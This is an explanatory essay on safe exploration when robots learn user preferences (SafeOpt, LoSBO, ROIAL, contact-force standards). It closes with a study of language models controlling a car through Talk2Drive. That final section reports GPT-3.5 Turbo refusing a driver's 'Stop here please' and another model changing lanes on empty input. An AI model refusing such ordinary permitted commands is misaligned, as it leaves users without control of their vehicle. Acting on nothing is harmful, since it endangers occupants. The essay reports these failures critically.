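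Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses in advance, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and comes close to the best setting it can reach. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes that there is no guarantee of reaching the best setting overall if an unsafe region separates it from the starting point. If the walking frame shook unpleasantly between 0.6 and 0.7 metres per second but ran smoothly above that, SafeOpt would never get past 0.6.

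*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version, StageOpt, which first widens the safe region and then looks for the best setting inside it. During the first stage, a clinician can ask patients only about comfort and measure benefit later. Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to adjust electrical stimulation of the spinal cord for patients with spinal cord injuries. They report that it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better way to stimulate the cord.

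### How safe exploration fails

SafeOpt depends on the user's comfort changing smoothly. Suppose her rating falls gradually from 7 at 0.4 metres per second to 6 at 0.6. Above that speed she has to take hurried steps, and her rating drops by 50 points per metre per second. At 0.65 her rating is 3.5, although SafeOpt certified that speed as safe. Balance may well fail this abruptly. If the designer guards against the drop by setting *L* to 50, SafeOpt can certify only 0.45 as the next speed, since 2.5 / 50 = 0.05. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt more generally on the grounds that *L* is critical for safety, designers typically don't know it, and a worst-case value is usually so large that it blocks further exploration.

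SafeOpt also needs a figure for how complicated the unknown function may be, which determines how wide the ranges of plausible ratings are. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, knew of no implementation that calculated these ranges as the theory requires. Programmers had instead used a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, such as two. To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function, with a target failure rate of 1% for the versions that used the theoretical formula:

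| How SafeOpt calculated its plausible ranges | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Theoretical formula, with too low a figure for complexity | 1,338 |
| Theoretical formula, with the correct figure | 0 |

All the runs used the same function, so the percentages don't predict how often SafeOpt would fail with a robot, but they do show that the guarantee can fail to hold when one input is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive the correct figure from realistic knowledge of an application, and that a very cautious guess can stop the algorithm from exploring at all.

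They propose a variant called LoSBO that certifies new settings without this figure. It takes the latest rating, then subtracts the largest possible error *E* in that rating, and *L* times the distance to the new setting. If the result is still above the minimum, the new setting is safe. When *L* and *E* are correct, this always holds, not just with high probability. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) describes another method that still starts from a known safe setting and assumes smoothness.

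An engineer can often bound a sensor's error, but bounding the error in a person's ratings is much harder. If the elderly user politely gives a frightening speed a 7 when she feels it deserves a 3, the error is 4 points, and a designer who allows for this has to set *E* to 4. Her rating of 7 at 0.4 metres per second then guarantees only that her true rating is at least 3, which is below the minimum, so LoSBO can't certify any higher speed from it. The robot needs either franker ratings or some physical sign of comfort, such as how steadily she walks.

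### Steering away from likely discomfort

Li and colleagues made a different choice in 2020 for ROIAL, the exoskeleton algorithm that learns which gaits a user finds "very bad". They considered methods such as SafeOpt too cautious for their purpose, because an occasional bad gait was tolerable for their volunteers. ROIAL tests a gait only if

estimated score + λ · standard deviation > boundary of "very bad".

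A negative λ makes the algorithm avoid doubtful gaits, and a positive one lets it try them. In the experiment with three volunteers, Li and colleagues set λ to 0.45. If the uncertainty about a score follows a normal distribution, this rule admits any gait with less than a 67% chance of being "very bad". That 67% corresponds to the tolerance in overdose control and is far above the 25% or 5% in the earlier example.

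A lower tolerance might not have made the predictions much worse. In simulations with λ at −0.45, which corresponds to a tolerance of 33%, ROIAL tried fewer bad gaits than a version that could test any gait. It predicted preferences among the acceptable gaits about as well as that version did, and predicted their labels slightly better. It used the trials saved on bad gaits to learn about acceptable ones.

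The volunteers in the experiment had no disabilities, and one had never used an exoskeleton. Li and colleagues write that firm conclusions about gait preferences will require tests on people with paralysis. For these users, an unstable gait may have worse consequences than a few uncomfortable steps, and a tolerance of 67% would be hard to defend.

### The price of caution

The simplest cautious method for the walking robot is to start at 0.2 metres per second and speed up in steps of 0.1 until the user objects. If users answer with perfect consistency, one with a threshold of 0.45 objects at the third step, when the robot reaches 0.5, and one with a threshold of 1.25 objects at the eleventh, when it reaches 1.3. The robot never exceeds either user's threshold by more than 0.1 metres per second.

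The halving search needs only four answers for either user, but it starts at 0.9, twice what the slower user can tolerate. It then tries 0.55, 0.375 and 0.4625, so three of its four trials are too fast for her. The slow climb takes fewer trials for her and is gentler, but its caution adds seven trials for the faster user.

If each step lasts ten metres, the faster user covers 110 metres in 168 seconds, compared with 88 seconds at her threshold, a one-time delay of 80 seconds. If the robot stayed at 0.7 metres per second because nobody told it to speed up, she would lose more than five minutes a day walking 500 metres daily. Starting slowly therefore loses little time as long as the robot goes on to test higher speeds.

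Real answers make the climb less accurate. With a steepness of 10, the user with a threshold of 1.25 has about a 55% chance of objecting before the robot reaches 1.3, since each step near her threshold gives her another chance to complain. A robot that stops for good at the first objection will usually settle too low. The robot should slow down at once, but it can try the doubtful speed again on another day to find out whether the complaint was typical.

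Larger steps reduce the number of trials but can overshoot the user's threshold by more. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* describes the traditional sequence in cancer trials, which increases the dose by 100%, then 67%, 50%, 40% and 33%. Starting from 0.2 metres per second, the first four increases would take the robot to 0.4, 0.67, 1.0 and 1.4. The faster user would object at the fourth step instead of the eleventh. For the elderly user, whose threshold is 0.7, the robot would go straight from 0.67, which suits her, to 1.0, which may make her fall. Although the percentages shrink, the steps in metres per second grow, so the largest increases come at the highest speeds, where a fall would do most harm.

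Under overdose control, the tolerance determines how much caution slows the robot's return to higher values. Suppose that after the complaint at 0.6 in the five-value example, the user answers "fine" to everything the robot tries. With a tolerance of 25%, the robot tests 0.4 and can return to 0.6 after two such answers, because the risk at 0.6 has fallen to 20%. With a tolerance of 5%, it needs eight answers, three at 0.2 before it may go to 0.4 and five at 0.4 before it may return to 0.6.

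Whether six more answers are too many depends on the user. They are a nuisance for the athlete, but eight slow walks down a corridor are a small burden for someone who has recently broken a hip. A better source of information, such as a physiotherapist's assessment, could narrow the prior and reduce the number of walks without adding risk.

### Limits that feedback cannot move

As with the athlete's limit of 1.5 metres per second, the designer has to base a safety limit on evidence other than the user's feedback, such as published standards.

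The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, includes limits on the force and pressure of contact between a robot and a person. These limits used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. They vary by body part and come from research on when contact begins to hurt healthy adults. ISO 10218 is meant for industrial workplaces, and a different standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

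Limits for healthy adults may be too high for a frail body. Old skin tears easily, and osteoporosis weakens the bones. Pain is also a poor guide for the elderly user, because the main danger to her is a fall. Suppose she weighs 60 kilograms and stands with her centre of mass 10 centimetres in front of her heels. A steady push at a height of 1.2 metres tips her backwards if its turning effect exceeds that of her weight:

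push × 1.2 > 60 × 9.8 × 0.1,

which gives a push of about 49 newtons if she doesn't step back or hold on to anything. This is roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag of potatoes. Spread over an area the size of a palm, it needn't hurt at all.

Her robot therefore needs lower limits than a factory robot. Age alone would be a poor basis for choosing them, for the same reason it is a poor basis for the first guess. A clinician could set the limits after testing her strength and balance, and revise them when her condition changes.

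*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) shows how a robot can learn preferences within such limits. Its main example is a robot arm that feeds people. For each bite, the robot chooses where to put the plate, how to hold its arm and which sauce to use. Fixed constraints rule out any plan in which the arm would hit something or couldn't reach. Many plans usually remain, and the robot uses learned constraints to choose among them. One learned constraint is a personal threshold between 0 and 1 for how much of the user's view the arm may block.

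While learning, the robot considers only plans that satisfy every fixed constraint, and among these it looks for the one whose acceptability to the user is most uncertain. An unlucky trial may annoy the user by blocking the television, but it shouldn't lead to a collision. The same structure would let the walking robot try different speeds below a limit that the learning system can't change.

Silver and colleagues tested the method online with 60 people over five imaginary meals. For each meal, participants compared the robot's personalised choices with those of a version that never learned. They significantly preferred the personalised choices at every meal after the first. But they were judging pictures and descriptions and were in no physical danger. Only one person took part in the test on a real robot. That person completed four meals online, then the robot served the fifth in person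 and moved the plate so that its arm wouldn't block the view. When the researchers added a drink, the robot applied the same learned threshold without further feedback.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this safety depends on whether the programmer has written the fixed constraints correctly. In one of their simulations, a robot learns how far a user in bed can reach by offering books at positions where it isn't sure she can take them. A real user might lean too far and fall out of bed unless the programmer had foreseen this and added a constraint against it.

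Fixed and personal limits can also leave no acceptable plan. Suppose the elderly user has to move at 0.8 metres per second to cross a road before the lights change. This is within the robot's safety limit of 1.5 but above her threshold of 0.7. The robot can wait for the next green light and ask whether she wants to cross faster, or look for a crossing with a longer signal. It should not exceed her threshold without asking.

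### When a language model handles the correction

A speed limit doesn't protect a user whose request never gets through. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, examined this risk in Talk2Drive, which turns a driver's spoken remarks into settings for a car. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, ran its published code with four language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (the code's default), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. For each model, they spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorway driving, junctions and parking. A speech recogniser transcribed each command, and the model chose one of several prepared programs for the car.

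| Model | Average time to respond | Longest time | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 105 s | 19 of 30 |

At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 86 metres in GPT-5.2's average response time and nearly three kilometres in Gemini's longest. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that write out their reasoning before answering are unsuitable for this task. Newer models may be quicker, but a designer has to know the longest possible delay, not just the average, and none of these tests establishes an upper limit.

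The agreement figures of 57% to 70% reported by Feakins and colleagues measure how often the models made the same choice as a simple keyword-based program, not how often they chose correctly. The program made odd choices, such as changing to the left lane in response to "Please speed up". All four models did the same, so each gained a point for an answer that many drivers would consider wrong. Where a model disagreed with the program, its choice may have been closer to what the driver wanted.

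When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models selected the stopping program. In another run, the recogniser returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to move to the left lane. A system that receives no words should ask the driver to repeat the command, or do nothing, instead of changing lanes.

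In one run, the driver said "You drive too aggressively", but the recogniser dropped the first word and left "drive too aggressively", which is close to an instruction to drive aggressively. The model still chose to adjust the speed, as it did for the full sentence in the other runs. This error is especially serious for a system that learns from corrections, because storing the shortened sentence in the driver's profile could make the system misinterpret the driver's preference on every later trip.

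Feakins and colleagues present their results as proof that such failures can happen, and 30 commands are too few to estimate how often they do. They also switched off Talk2Drive's memory, so the tests don't show whether a driver's history would prevent some errors or make them persist. No car moved during the tests, and the commands came from a laptop rather than a noisy vehicle, so speech recognition was probably easier than it would be on a real journey.

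Talk2Drive's check for dangerous settings can't help with a refusal, because there is no setting to block and the car carries on as before. The designer of the walking robot can avoid the problem by handling "stop" without the language model. A button on the handle, or a simple recogniser that detects only that word, can brake the frame immediately, while the language model interprets remarks such as "a bit slower". The simple recogniser will sometimes stop the robot when the user has said "don't stop". At walking pace in a corridor, a gentle halt delays her by a few seconds. The same mistake on a motorway could cause a crash, so a car would need a different response, such as slowing down gradually and moving out of traffic.
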